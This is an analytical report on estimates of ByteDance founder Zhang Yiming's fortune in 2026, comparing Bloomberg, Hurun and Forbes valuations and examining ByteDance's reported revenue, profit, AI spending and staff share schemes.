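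Prices of $550 billion and more reflect the TikTok sale, and in April several buyers were reportedly interested even as the seller asked for more. Hu, writing for the Chinese business site Bamboo Works, suggests they may be interested because investors now value Douyin, TikTok and Doubao separately and add up the values, rather than treating ByteDance as the owner of one successful app. This helps explain the high price, but it doesn't show that anyone paid it.

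Bloomberg uses the values that investors assign to their own ByteDance stakes, but these don't establish what the company is worth, because a valuation near $550 billion may be based partly on General Atlantic's asking price.

For someone selling $200 million of shares, the outside price is probably the better guide, since buyers exist for blocks of that size. It is a much weaker guide to the value of Zhang's stake, which is worth more than 90 times as much as the shares in the April sale even if ByteDance is valued at $400 billion. The buyback is closer in scale, but his stake is still 14 times larger than the whole offer. A range of $400 billion to $550 billion seems reasonable for ByteDance, and small sales are more likely to be priced in the upper part of that range.

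### Zhang's fortune at $400 billion

Zhang's 21% stake is worth $84 billion at ByteDance's own valuation, or about $76 billion after Bloomberg's 10% discount. The table repeats the calculation for the other prices and compares the results with Bloomberg's September figures for his rivals, $104.8 billion for Adani and $81.3 billion for Ambani.

| ByteDance valuation, $ billion | Zhang, no discount | Place in Asia | Zhang, 10% discount | Place in Asia |
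|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 84.0 | second | 75.6 | third |
| 480 | 100.8 | second | 90.7 | second |
| 550 | 115.5 | first | 104.0 | second |
| 600 | 126.0 | first | 113.4 | first |

With the discount, Zhang needed ByteDance to be valued at about $555 billion to pass Adani in September, and only the share sale that valued it above $600 billion was high enough. Without the discount, he needed about $499 billion, so General Atlantic's price would also have been enough. There is a good case for leaving the discount out here, because these prices presumably already allow for political risk.

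Forbes estimated Zhang's fortune at $84 billion on November 2, about three weeks after ByteDance announced the employee buyback. That is exactly 21% of the $400 billion valuation, so Forbes may have valued a 21% stake without applying a discount. A different stake and valuation could also give the same figure.

It is unclear whether Bloomberg changed its own estimate after the November offer. The Business Times' report of the offer mentions Zhang but not any change in his net worth. The March 2025 buyback, at a $312 billion valuation, is a precedent for including one. Pakistan Today's *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming becomes China’s richest person at $57.5 billion* credits it with part of the jump in his fortune, though the buyback lowered the average.

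The new price would have the same effect. If the September estimate used three marks that averaged $558 billion, adding a fourth at $400 billion would lower the average to about $519 billion. Zhang's fortune would fall from $105.5 billion to about $98 billion, putting him second to Adani on the September figures. But Bloomberg may already have had the chance to include this price. According to 凤凰网, the $241.35 price had been circulating since early September, before Zhang took first place, yet reports of that month's revision mention only the fund managers.

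The choice of share price also affects how large a gain AI would have to explain. At ByteDance's own buyback prices, with no discount, Zhang's stake rose from $65.5 billion in early 2025 to $84 billion in autumn 2026, a gain of 28%, or less than $19 billion. Bloomberg's estimate rose by 83%, or $48 billion.

### Moving the listing deadline to 2030

A stock market listing would settle much of this disagreement, because it would give ByteDance's shares a public price every trading day. In January 2026 The Information wrote that the company might go public within a couple of years, now that it had resolved the dispute over TikTok in the US. But ByteDance's board concluded in early May that a listing was unlikely soon, according to two people cited in Sender's column. Another person, who knew the board's thinking, asked why Zhang would list the company when its valuation would only keep rising.

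One practical reason for ByteDance to wait before listing, according to Hu, is that it doesn't urgently need the cash. Hu suggests that it could start by listing some of its smaller businesses. Sender expects ByteDance to list eventually, probably in Hong Kong, and quotes a Bank of America banker who thinks a value of $1 trillion is entirely possible. Banks earn fees from large listings, which gives bankers some reason to be optimistic about them.

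ByteDance has a deadline by which it must either go public or give outside shareholders the right to sell back their entire stakes. The November letter included the company's proposal to extend that deadline by four years, to December 11, 2030. The current deadline must therefore fall in December 2026, only weeks after the letter.

The right to sell could be very expensive for ByteDance. At a $400 billion valuation, buying back the 58% that global institutions owned in 2024 would cost $232 billion, more than four times ByteDance's reported profit for 2025. The price investors could demand under the agreement is not public, and most might prefer to stay. Still, ByteDance has an obvious reason to want the extension, and the $6 billion buyback may be partly meant to make it acceptable to investors who want to leave.

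The prospect of a listing also affects what outsiders will pay for shares, because it gives them a way to sell. Suppose an investor wants a return of 10% a year and expects ByteDance to list at a valuation of $600 billion. If the listing were about to happen, the investor could buy at a valuation close to $600 billion. If it were four years away and the expected valuation were the same, the investor could buy at a valuation of at most about $410 billion. But ByteDance would probably grow in those four years, which would make up for some or all of the wait.

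DigitalToday reports that ByteDance's valuation approached $400 billion in April 2021, when a listing of Douyin was under discussion, and later fell to around $300 billion after the company put its plans on hold. Chinese regulators were also tightening their control of technology companies in that period, so the delay was probably not the only cause of the fall. If Sender's price was current, the board's decision in May 2026 did not cause a similar fall.

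If investors accept the new deadline, Zhang's fortune could remain an estimate until the end of 2030.

### The 300 million shares for AI staff

The letter also described a plan to offer employees in ByteDance's AI division 300 million shares. These are very unlikely to be ordinary ByteDance shares, because the company has only about 1.66 billion of them. An offer of 300 million would be 18% of the company, almost as much as Zhang owns, and would be worth $72 billion at the buyback price.

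The Business Times describes them as shares that "track the value of its AI business", which fits a scheme ByteDance already had. In May 2026, Benzinga's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Is Reportedly Offering AI Staff A Sweet Deal*, citing the Financial Times, reported that staff at Seed, the division that develops the Doubao models, could buy "Doubao stock" at $13 a unit. ByteDance had never before tied shares to a single part of its business. Two days later, Jiemian's *ByteDance AI staff can opt to receive bonuses in "Doubao shares"* corrected one detail, citing a person familiar with the scheme who said that there was no formal subscription and that staff could choose to take their year-end bonuses in this form.

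Doubao shares are virtual, which normally means that the company promises to pay employees based on the shares' value but gives them no ownership or vote. The Standard's *ByteDance hikes Doubao virtual share price nearly 15pc to boost AI talent* gives the internal price as $13.08 in April, $14.85 in June and $17.02 in August. At the August price, 300 million Doubao shares would be worth about $5.1 billion, a far more believable sum for a staff plan than $72 billion. The new awards are therefore almost certainly Doubao shares or something very similar.

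Virtual shares of this kind would leave Zhang's 21% stake unchanged, because they don't add to the number of ordinary shares. But if ByteDance eventually paid out the full $5.1 billion, his part of the cost would be about $1.1 billion, before any tax savings.

ByteDance is using the scheme to compete for AI researchers. Some staff can exchange part of their cash salary for Doubao shares, up to 20% at certain grades and 25% to 30% at higher ones. A researcher who does so gains if the AI business succeeds, even if growth slows at Douyin or TikTok. Zhang recently told the AI team to aim to compete with the leading US labs within three years, according to The Business Times, so ByteDance has a strong reason to keep its researchers.

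The Doubao share price is also the only reported price for ByteDance's AI business alone. It rose by 30% in the four months to August, while the price of ordinary shares in ByteDance's buybacks rose by 20% in a year. This suggests that ByteDance's managers think its AI business is gaining value faster than the rest of the company. But they set the Doubao price themselves, no outside buyer has tested it, and a rising price helps them keep staff.

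The unit price alone is also not enough to value the AI business, because the value depends on the total number of units. ByteDance has not published what fraction of the total 300 million units would be. If they were a tenth, to take a hypothetical figure, the August price would value the business at $51 billion. If they were a twentieth, also hypothetical, it would be worth $102 billion, about a quarter of ByteDance's value in the buyback.

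## What the Hurun list says about Zhang and other AI fortunes

On October 27, 2026, six weeks after Bloomberg ranked Zhang first in Asia, the Hurun Research Institute ranked him first in China with CNY 670 billion, or about $100 billion. That was CNY 200 billion (43%) more than a year earlier, and the largest fortune ever to top the Hurun China Rich List. Rupert Hoogewerf, whose Chinese name is Hurun, has published the list every year since 1999. The 2026 list shows people's wealth as of September 1, whereas Bloomberg updates its index daily.

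News reports converted the same CNY 670 billion into different dollar amounts because they used different exchange rates. *AI fuels Chinese tech executives’ climb in wealth rankings* (Liu, 2026) gives $94 billion, and *ByteDance’s Zhang Regains Crown as China’s Richest Man on Hurun List* (Yicai, 2026) gives $100.5 billion. Hurun measures growth in yuan. The yuan rose against the dollar over the year, so Zhang's gain was larger in dollars, at about 52%.

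### How Hurun valued ByteDance

Hurun values unlisted companies by comparing them with similar listed ones and applying the industry's usual ratio of share price to profit, according to EconoTimes' *Zhang Yiming Tops Hurun’s 2026 China Rich List at US$99.7 Billion* (2026). It checks its information with entrepreneurs, regulators and industry experts, but admits that it may miss or undervalue people whose holdings are hard to identify. In 2013, Hoogewerf called valuing China's richest "as much an art as it is a science", according to China Speakers Bureau (2013).

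Hoogewerf valued ByteDance at CNY 3.3 trillion ($495 billion) and put Zhang's stake at more than 20%. Zhang's CNY 670 billion fortune is 20.3% of that valuation, so Hurun seems to have multiplied the company's value by his stake and taken off little or nothing for political risk.

Bloomberg's September estimate implies that ByteDance is worth about $558 billion before a risk discount, 13% more than Hurun's valuation. But Bloomberg deducts more for risk than Hurun does, which removes most of that difference and partly explains why their estimates of Zhang's fortune are within 5% of each other.

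Hurun probably based its CNY 3.3 trillion valuation of ByteDance on share sales and the values investors assign to their stakes, as Bloomberg does, rather than on the share prices of similar listed companies. Shares in Tencent, the obvious Chinese comparison, fell, cutting the fortune of its founder, Ma Huateng, by 26%. A valuation based on such companies should have fallen too, especially as ByteDance's profit reportedly fell in the first half of 2026, but Hurun's figure rose steeply.

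Hurun had also used the same valuation of ByteDance before September. Dou (2026), in *China’s ByteDance, Ant Group, Shein Rank Among Top 10*, reports that Hurun valued the company at CNY 3.3 trillion in its June index of unlisted start-ups. That was $485 billion at the time, close to the average valuation of about $491 billion behind Bloomberg's June estimate. Although Hurun is a separate organization, its estimate is probably not independent evidence of what ByteDance is worth.

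According to 凤凰网, Hurun said Zhang's fortune had grown further between September 1 and the list's publication. During those weeks, ByteDance offered its staff a share price that valued the company at only $400 billion.

### Forbes's lower estimate

*China's 100 Richest 2025* (2025) reports that Forbes put Zhang's fortune at $69.3 billion in November 2025. Forbes's estimate was the same on July 25, 2026, when Khương (2026), in *5 richest billionaires in China own more than 251 billion USD*, listed him 27th in the world. During those eight months, the sale of TikTok's US business closed and Bloomberg's estimate of his fortune passed $90 billion. Forbes's estimate had reached $84 billion by November 2.

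Zhang became the richest person in China on Forbes's list in January 2026, though his own listed fortune had not changed. Zhong Shanshan's had fallen from $77.1 billion to $68 billion, according to The Standard's *ByteDance founder tops Forbes China Rich List as AI newcomer debuts* (2026).

| Estimate | ByteDance's value, $ billion | Deduction for risk | Zhang's fortune, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
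| Bloomberg, mid-September 2026 | 558 (worked backwards) | 10% (assumed) | 105.5 |
| Hurun, September 1, 2026 | 495 | little or none | 100.5 |
| Forbes, November 2, 2026 | 400 (if the stake is 21%) | none (assumed) | 84.0 |

### What Hurun counts as an AI fortune

Hoogewerf called AI the biggest source of wealth on the list. He said 160 of the 1,529 people on it, about one in ten, now make their money from AI. In Chinese, Hurun describes this group as people involved in AI who have it as their leading direction. That description sets no threshold, such as a minimum share of revenue from AI.

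Hurun also says that nobody on its lists up to 2019 had AI as a main business. Zhang was already a billionaire by then, so Hurun's category evidently leaves out recommendation algorithms. It is unclear whether he is among the 160 now. If he is, Hurun is counting his whole CNY 670 billion as AI wealth, including what he had before Doubao existed.

The count also seems to depend on what Hurun counts as AI. In March 2026 Hurun's global list had only 114 billionaires from AI companies, according to China Speakers Bureau's *Rupert Hoogewerf*. The China list has a lower cut-off of CNY 5 billion (about $740 million), but 77% of the people on it are dollar billionaires. If that share holds for the AI group, it includes about 123 billionaires in China alone. Some of them will have become billionaires since then, but China Speakers Bureau also notes that Hurun linked only two of China's new billionaires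 directly to AI in March. The October list therefore probably uses a broader definition, perhaps one that includes suppliers of chips and other parts.

### The other AI fortunes

The table shows the top ten. 东方财富网's *超6000亿！胡润百富榜出炉 张一鸣断层领先* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site, gives several of the changes.

| Rank | Name | Main business | Fortune, CNY billion | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
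| 1 | Zhang Yiming | ByteDance | 670 | +43% |
| 2 | Zhong Shanshan | bottled water | 410 | −23% |
| 3 | Robin Zeng | batteries | 385 | +17% |
| 4 | Ma Huateng | Tencent | 346 | −26% |
| 5 | He Xiangjian and family | home appliances | 310 | +12% |
| 6 | Chen Jianhua and Fan Hongwei | petrochemicals, shipbuilding | 302 | up sharply |
| 7 | Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek | 280 | new |
| 8 | Ding Lei | NetEase (online games) | 275 | −14% |
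| 9 | Li Ka-shing and son | Hong Kong conglomerate | 253 | not reported |
| 10 | Chen Tianshi | Cambricon | 205 | +14% |

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, which develops AI models and makes many of them free to download. His CNY 280 billion is the largest fortune on the list from a company that does little besides AI. Hurun's global list put him at CNY 33 billion in March 2025, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek founder three times richer than OpenAI's Altman*. He first appeared on the China list in October 2026, although the earlier figure was already far above its cut-off. Hoogewerf says DeepSeek has not yet fully commercialized its work. Liang's fortune therefore mainly reflects what investors expect the company to earn.

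Chen Tianshi's company, Cambricon, designs AI chips and is publicly traded, so his fortune can be valued from its share price. In Xinhua's *China's AI chip firms lead 2025 top 50 ranking* (2026), Hoogewerf partly attributes Cambricon's success to US restrictions on exports of advanced chips, which pushed China to make more of its own. Other suppliers did even better. Zhu Yiming, who founded two memory-chip companies, has CNY 109 billion, about nine times as much as a year earlier. Wang Weixiu and Wang Xiaodong, a father and son whose company makes optical parts for data centers, gained CNY 82 billion.

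The choice of date can greatly change the size of a fortune on the list. Wang Xingxing, who founded the robot maker Unitree, was briefly worth more than CNY 130 billion after the company listed in August 2026, but Hurun put his fortune at CNY 69.5 billion as of September 1.

These gains went to relatively few people. Hurun found that 785 fortunes grew, including those of newcomers, while 911 shrank or stayed the same. The ten largest gains made up more than half of the list's total increase of CNY 2.1 trillion. One of these ten gains went to Chen Jianhua and Fan Hongwei, whose money comes from petrochemicals and ships, not AI.

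### Why consumer and property fortunes fell

Hoogewerf described a "two-speed economy" in which AI, chips and robotics surged while consumer goods, property and traditional manufacturing declined. The sectors did diverge, but the largest falls had little to do with AI.

Lei Jun, founder of the phone and car maker Xiaomi, lost CNY 157 billion, almost half his fortune. City News Service reported that he had gained CNY 196 billion in 2025, the most of anyone on that year's list. His remaining CNY 169 billion is still 30% more than he had in 2024. Zhong lost CNY 120 billion, mainly because shares fell in Wantai, a pharmaceutical company he owns. His water business stayed healthy, and his fortune is still 20% above its 2024 level. In 凤凰网科技's *张一鸣以6700亿元登顶中国首富，刷新中国首富财富纪录* (2026), Hoogewerf calls falls like these a rational correction after the previous year's surge. A correction fits these numbers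 better than a lasting shift from consumer goods to AI does.

Property fortunes have been declining for much longer. Wang Jianlin, a property developer, topped the list in 2016 with $32.1 billion, according to Fortune (2016). The same sum would put him about tenth today. By 2021 the top ten had no property tycoons for the first time since the list began, which Fortune (2021) links to Beijing's limits on developers' debt. In 2026 no mainland developer made even the top 100, where the only property fortunes left belong to Hong Kong families. The developers' decline made room at the top of the list for other industries, but it was well under way before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so AI can't have started it.

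### How much of Zhang's gain came from AI

Hoogewerf said almost all of Zhang's gain came "on the back of AI". He explained in a longer Chinese statement, quoted by 凤凰网, that Douyin, TikTok and Doubao had together made ByteDance one of the world's most valuable technology companies, and that progress in AI had led the market to reassess the company. His claim is therefore about what investors expect, and could be true even if Doubao has not yet earned any money.

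A ranking can show how much a fortune grew and when, but not why. Comparing Zhang with others on the list gives at least some indication of why his grew.

The founders of China's other big internet companies all became poorer. Besides Ma Huateng and Ding Lei, Jack Ma of the e-commerce group Alibaba lost 12% of his fortune. A general rise in Chinese internet shares therefore can't explain Zhang's gain, which supports Hoogewerf's argument. But Tencent and Alibaba also invest heavily in AI, so having AI products was not enough to make a founder richer. ByteDance differed in having China's most popular chatbot, but it had also just escaped a US ban on TikTok. And because it is unlisted, a fall in the stock market affects estimates of its value more slowly.

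The timing fits both explanations. Hurun's earlier lists show these figures for Zhang:

| Hurun list | Zhang's fortune, $ billion |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | 52.8 |
| October 2024 | 49.3 |
| October 2025 | about 66 |
| March 2026 | 79 |
| October 2026 | 100.5 |

The Standard's *Elon Musk secures worlds richest title in Hurun Global Rich List 2026* (2026) gives the March figure, which Hurun calculated as of January 15. By that figure, about $21 billion of the roughly $34 billion Zhang gained between the last two October lists came after January 15. The TikTok sale closed one week after that date, but Doubao was also growing quickly in those months, and investors had known about the planned sale since 2025. The dates therefore don't show how much of the gain came from the sale and how much from Doubao.

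Analysts estimated that Zhang's share of TikTok's US business was worth about $8 billion at most. Even if investors had gone from treating that share as worthless to counting its full value, the change would explain only a quarter of his gain. The end of the dispute may have added more than that to his fortune, because it also made a stock market listing easier and a ban in other countries less likely.

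Ordinary growth could explain much more of the increase. ByteDance's revenue reportedly rose by about 30% in the first half of 2026. If the company's value had risen at the same rate, Zhang would have gained CNY 141 billion, or 70% of his actual gain, even if investors hadn't changed their minds about AI. The best argument for Hoogewerf's explanation is that profit fell over the same period. Investors don't usually pay 40% more for a company that is earning less unless they expect higher profits later, and ByteDance's would most likely come from AI.

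Explanations for Zhang's wealth have changed from year to year. When he first topped the Hurun list, in 2024, Fortune (2024) credited TikTok's popularity. *Bottled Water Tycoon Zhong Shanshan Overtakes Zhang Yiming* (Xu, 2025) linked his latest gain to AI, while Forbes's article two weeks later instead mentioned TikTok's reprieve in the US.

AI may well be the largest single reason for Zhang's gain in 2026. But it could explain "almost all" of the gain only if the end of the TikTok dispute and a year of growth in ByteDance's other businesses contributed almost nothing, and the Hurun list contains no evidence of that.

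## What ByteDance's reported accounts show

ByteDance doesn't publish full accounts. Tubefilter (2024), an American news site about online video, notes that a private company doesn't have to release quarterly results as Alphabet does. Nearly everything outsiders know about ByteDance's revenue and profit therefore comes from unnamed people who have seen the figures and described them to reporters. Reporters rarely explain which accounting definitions these people used, and the choice of definition can change the profit figure a lot.

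TikTok's British company, which runs the app in the UK, the rest of Europe and Latin America, has to file public accounts. Its revenue rose 45.7% to $9.1 billion in 2025 and it made its first profit, according to 蓝洞新消费's *TikTok欧洲和拉美营收91亿美元，首次盈利* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Forbes story. The company's revenue is less than 5% of ByteDance's total.

### Revenue in 2025

ByteDance's revenue rose 29% to about $200 billion in 2025, according to The Information's sources, whom 董 cites in *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta，但受AI投入拖累，利润降至200亿美元*, an article on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that revenue rose 20% to $186 billion. Both estimates start from about $155 billion in 2024, so they differ only in how much revenue grew in 2025.

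Growth rates at home and abroad support the higher figure. Revenue rose nearly 20% in China and nearly 50% elsewhere, according to Caixin's *ByteDance’s Profit Plunges 70% on Aggressive AI Spending* (2026). Sacra puts overseas revenue in 2024 at $39 billion, which leaves $116 billion for China. Applying the two growth rates gives $58 billion abroad and $139 billion at home, or about $198 billion in total. The total would be $186 billion only if overseas revenue had grown no faster than revenue in China, which the British filing alone makes hard to believe.

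### Conflicting figures for 2025 profit

Estimates of ByteDance's net profit in 2025 range from about $10 billion to roughly $50 billion.

The $50 billion figure began as a forecast. In December 2025, Bloomberg's *TikTok Owner ByteDance on Track for $50 Billion Profit in 2025* (2025) cited people familiar with the matter who said that ByteDance had earned about $40 billion in three quarters and was heading for $50 billion. By May 2026 Bloomberg was describing the same sum as profit already earned. The $48 billion figure was also a forecast. A February 2026 Reuters story, carried by Daily Sabah, said profit "could reach" about that amount. In September The Information's sources gave $42 billion, up 27%, for the completed year.

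The $42 billion figure is the best of the three because it is the most recent and fits the other numbers from the same sources, but it probably uses a different definition of profit from Bloomberg's. The Information's figures for 2026 imply that ByteDance earned between $20 billion and $22 billion in the first half of 2025. To reach Bloomberg's $40 billion by the end of September, it would have needed to earn at least $18 billion in the third quarter, leaving only $2 billion for the fourth if the year's total was $42 billion. Profit is unlikely to have fallen that much in three months, even with heavy spending on AI.

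The lowest profit figure uses another definition of profit. In April 2026, Chinese media reported that ByteDance's profit had fallen more than 70% in 2025. The South China Morning Post calculated that this would put profit at around $10 billion, down from $33 billion, according to Index.vn. News outlets blamed AI spending in their headlines. Li Liang, a vice president at ByteDance's Douyin Group, responded in a public post that the 70% fall was calculated under International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), the accounting rules used in most countries outside the US. He said the figure included changes in the cost of preferred shares and employees' options, and that profit excluding these changes had grown, according to The Standard's *ByteDance profit plunges over 70pc in 2025 on surging AI spending*.

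Preferred shares can reduce a company's reported profit when the company becomes more valuable. Investors in private companies often hold shares that they can sell back to the company under certain conditions. Under IFRS, these shares generally count as debt. As the company's value rises, it owes those investors more on paper, and it may have to record the increase as a loss even though no money has left its accounts.

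ByteDance's outside investors have a sell-back right of this kind, and their 58% of the company was worth $174 billion at the 2024 valuation of $300 billion. If all of those shares counted as debt, an 18% rise in their value would cut reported profit by $32 billion, from $42 billion to $10 billion. The actual calculation is not public and also includes the options, but part of the reported fall in profit may have happened because ByteDance became more valuable.

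Li had an interest in making the results look better. But the estimates of $42 billion to $50 billion all support the claim that profit grew excluding these items, so the 70% fall is poor evidence of what AI cost ByteDance in 2025.

### The first half of 2026

On September 15, 2026, the day before Bloomberg reported that Zhang had become Asia's richest person, news came out that ByteDance's profit was falling. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* cited three people with knowledge of the results, reporting that revenue had risen about 30% to roughly $120 billion while net profit had dropped by a single-digit percentage. ByteDance did not comment on the figures, according to 观察者网's *因加大AI投入，报道称字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026).

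The revenue figure agrees with earlier estimates. Sacra estimates that ByteDance took in just over $43 billion in the first quarter of 2025 and about $48 billion in the second. Adding 30% to the total for the two quarters gives $118 billion.

The table shows how the profit margin, the share of revenue left as profit, has changed. The figures for the two halves of 2025 were calculated backwards from the growth rates The Information reported.

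| Period | Revenue, $ billion | Net profit, $ billion | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 155 | 33 | 21% |
| First half of 2025 | 92 | 20–22 | 22–24% |
| Second half of 2025 | 108 | 20–22 | 19–20% |
| First half of 2026 | 120 | 20 | 17% |

ByteDance's profit has been roughly flat for three half-years while its revenue has grown. If profit had grown as fast as revenue, it would have reached between $26 billion and $29 billion in the first half of 2026, so rising costs reduced profit by $6 billion to $9 billion.

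Most of that probably went on AI. ByteDance was already spending more on AI chips, model development and computing in the second half of 2025, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Yang's *ByteDance profit drops over 70% as AI spending surges*, and the company told shareholders that technology investment would rise again in 2026. But AI may not explain all of it, since Li also blamed slower e-commerce growth in China for the lower margin in late 2025, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026).

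No third-quarter figures for ByteDance seem to have leaked by early December. Its listed competitors had reported theirs by then, including the food delivery company Meituan, which did so on November 27, according to 第一财经's *美团：第三季度收入1156亿元，同比增长21.6%* (2026).

### Where the revenue comes from

More than 30% of ByteDance's revenue in the first half of 2026, or at least $36 billion, came from outside China, mostly from TikTok. Douyin remained the largest single source of revenue overall. The leaked results don't divide revenue by type of business, so any finer breakdown depends on estimates.

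A commentator on 凤凰网 names advertising, e-commerce and local services (such as restaurant vouchers) as ByteDance's three main sources of revenue in China, and estimates that growth in all three is slowing. The value of goods sold through its Chinese e-commerce business grew by nearly 30% in 2025 but only about 15% in the first half of 2026. Growth in local services slowed from 50% to perhaps 30%. The commentator estimates that Chinese advertising grew by between 10% and 20% in 2025, but infers this from what remains after accounting for the other two.

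By the same estimates, revenue in China grew by less than 20% in the first half. Revenue abroad must have grown by more than 50% for the total to rise by 30%. ByteDance's fastest growth was therefore at TikTok, in advertising and shopping.

TikTok Shop, which lets people buy products inside the app, sold goods worth $50.3 billion in the first half, 92% more than a year earlier, according to 钛媒体. US sales more than doubled to about $11.8 billion. Most of this money goes to the sellers, so it does not count as ByteDance's revenue. If ByteDance kept an assumed 10% in commissions and fees, it would have earned about $5 billion. 钛媒体 also expects TikTok's US advertising revenue to grow from $11.8 billion in 2025 to $13.4 billion in 2026. It gives the growth rate as 27.9%, but the two amounts imply about 14%, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong.

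There are no comparable figures for ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, or for live streaming, where viewers buy virtual gifts for performers and ByteDance keeps a share. AI subscriptions can't have added much in the first half, because Doubao Work, a paid assistant for professionals, launched only in June.

A national estimate sets a rough upper limit on what ByteDance earned from generative AI. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports the research firm Rhodium Group's estimate that all of China's AI models together had annual recurring revenue of about $10.7 billion. Annual recurring revenue is what customers would pay over a year at the current rate, so half a year comes to about $5.4 billion. Even if ByteDance had earned all of it, generative AI would have made up less than 5% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. If none of that money had existed a year earlier,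 it would explain only about a fifth of the $28 billion by which ByteDance's revenue grew.

ByteDance's real share must be much smaller, since DeepSeek, Alibaba and others also sell AI. But Rhodium's figure covers only direct sales, so it would exclude any extra advertising that ByteDance sells because generative AI makes ads cheaper to produce or because a newer model improves Douyin's recommendations.

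ByteDance's revenue depends much more on recommendation algorithms than on generative AI, which directly brings in a few percent of it at most. ByteDance can sell so much advertising and merchandise because its recommendation algorithms keep people watching. The commentator on 凤凰网 calls this its true main business and says its apps take up 40% of the time people spend on China's top 50 apps, compared with 29% for Tencent's.

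### Capital expenditure and the bank loan

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which for ByteDance now means mainly data centers and chips. Its plans for 2026 grew quickly:

- The original plan was CNY 160 billion (about $23 billion), including CNY 85 billion for AI chips and computing centers, according to EqualOcean.
- By early May ByteDance had raised its plan by at least 25% and was giving a larger share to Chinese-made AI chips, as Feng (2026) reports in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*. Measured from the original plan, that would be at least $29 billion.
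- Later that month it was discussing as much as $70 billion, more than double what it spent in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026).
- By August it had also discussed $100 billion for 2027, if business conditions stayed good, according to 鞭牛士Bianews' *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026), which relays another Bloomberg story.

The $70 billion was an upper limit under discussion, and how much ByteDance has spent is unknown. That sum would be equal to about half of the $139 billion that Rhodium expects 13 listed Chinese firms to spend in total on AI infrastructure in 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to $725 billion in total, or an average of up to about $181 billion each.

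Bloomberg's sources said in May that ByteDance expected to pay for much of this from its profits, but they were relying on the $50 billion figure for 2025. At the pace of the first half, ByteDance would earn about $40 billion in 2026, which is $30 billion less than the most it discussed spending.

It has since borrowed almost exactly that much. In July ByteDance began looking for a $20 billion loan, and banks offered more than $30 billion, as Dina (2026) reports in *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia's second-biggest loan this year*. ByteDance decided to take $29.6 billion, nearly three times the $10.8 billion it borrowed in 2024. The loan runs for three years and can be extended to five. The banks were still settling their shares and had not formally signed on September 3, according to 鞭牛士Bianews, but by mid-September 董 described the loan as completed.

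The loan may match the shortfall partly by coincidence. ByteDance plans to use the money mainly for general corporate purposes, and its existing cash is not public. Profit is also an imperfect guide to available cash, because companies spread the cost of equipment over several years in their accounts.

ByteDance spreads the cost of a server over the years it expects to use it, which accountants call depreciation. If it spent $70 billion on equipment that lasted five years, it would subtract $14 billion a year from profit, equal to a third of its 2025 profit. Little of the 2026 spending can have been counted in the first-half results, so profit will come under more pressure in 2027 unless revenue grows enough to cover the added depreciation.

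AI sales alone are far from covering a $70 billion program, since even a full year of revenue from all of China's AI models, $10.7 billion, would pay for only 15% of it.

When ByteDance borrows to build data centers, it gains assets along with the debt, so the borrowing doesn't in itself make Zhang poorer. The effect on his fortune depends on whether the data centers are worth what they cost. If ByteDance spent $70 billion on data centers worth half that, his 21% share of the loss would be about $7 billion.

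### Is ByteDance cheap?

The table shows ByteDance's value divided by its yearly profit, at the company's buyback valuation of $400 billion and at General Atlantic's $550 billion.

| Measure of profit | Profit, $ billion | Ratio at $400 billion | Ratio at $550 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, Bloomberg's figure | 50 | 8.0 | 11.0 |
| 2025, The Information's figure | 42 | 9.5 | 13.1 |
| First half of 2026, doubled | 40 | 10.0 | 13.8 |
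| 2025 under IFRS, estimated | 10 | 40 | 55 |

The last row is a misleading measure of the business, for the reasons Li gave. On the other measures, ByteDance is valued at 8 to 14 times its profit.

Meta is valued at about twice as much as ByteDance for each dollar of profit. It was worth about $1.7 trillion in September 2026, or 28 times its 2025 profit of around $60 billion. A large one-off tax charge lowered that profit, so Meta's normal ratio is somewhat lower. The two companies are otherwise very similar. Meta's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $117 billion, also up 30%.

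Tencent is arguably a fairer comparison than Meta, because it has the same regulators as ByteDance and many of the same customers. It earned $16.8 billion in the first half, or about $34 billion at a yearly rate. Hurun valued the fortune of its founder, Ma Huateng, at about $52 billion in September, and Ma owns less than a tenth of the company. Tencent was therefore probably worth more than $500 billion, at least 15 times its annualized profit. That ratio is higher than ByteDance's, but much closer to it than Meta's is.

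Ke Yan, an analyst at DZT Research in Singapore, argued in June that ByteDance "still looks cheap on fundamentals" even after investors had raised their valuations, according to Free Malaysia Today. Yan thought the sale of TikTok's US business had allowed that increase by removing a threat to the rest of the company. The ratios support Yan's view. At Meta's ratio of value to profit, ByteDance would be worth about $1.2 trillion based on its 2025 profit, and Zhang's stake would be worth about $250 billion.

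But there are good reasons for a low ratio. A buyer of ByteDance shares can't check the accounts, can't easily sell, and has little say in a company where Zhang reportedly holds most of the votes. Growth in China is slowing, and TikTok could face a very large fine from the European Union. Planned spending on data centers may exceed the company's entire profit. Yan spoke three months before the fall in profit became public.

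Meta is also spending heavily on AI, so AI spending can't be the main reason for its higher ratio. The restrictions on shareholders and the risks of being a Chinese company probably explain more of the difference. ByteDance looks cheap for what it earns, but some of that gap would remain while it stayed private. A stock market listing would help with the first two problems, but not with Zhang's control.

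### How value can rise while profit falls

A company's value depends on the profit investors expect over many years, so it can rise in a year when profit falls. For example, a company that is expected to earn $40 billion a year forever is worth $400 billion to investors who want a return of 10% a year. If it spends an extra $5 billion a year on AI for four years, its profit falls to $35 billion in those years. If investors expect AI to then add $10 billion a year to the original $40 billion, the company is worth about $452 billion today. If they expect AI to add only $1 billion a year, it is worth about $391 billion.

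The accounts would look the same in both cases for four years. ByteDance's investors may have to wait about that long, since Zhang reportedly told staff that the company would catch up with the most advanced AI in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest.

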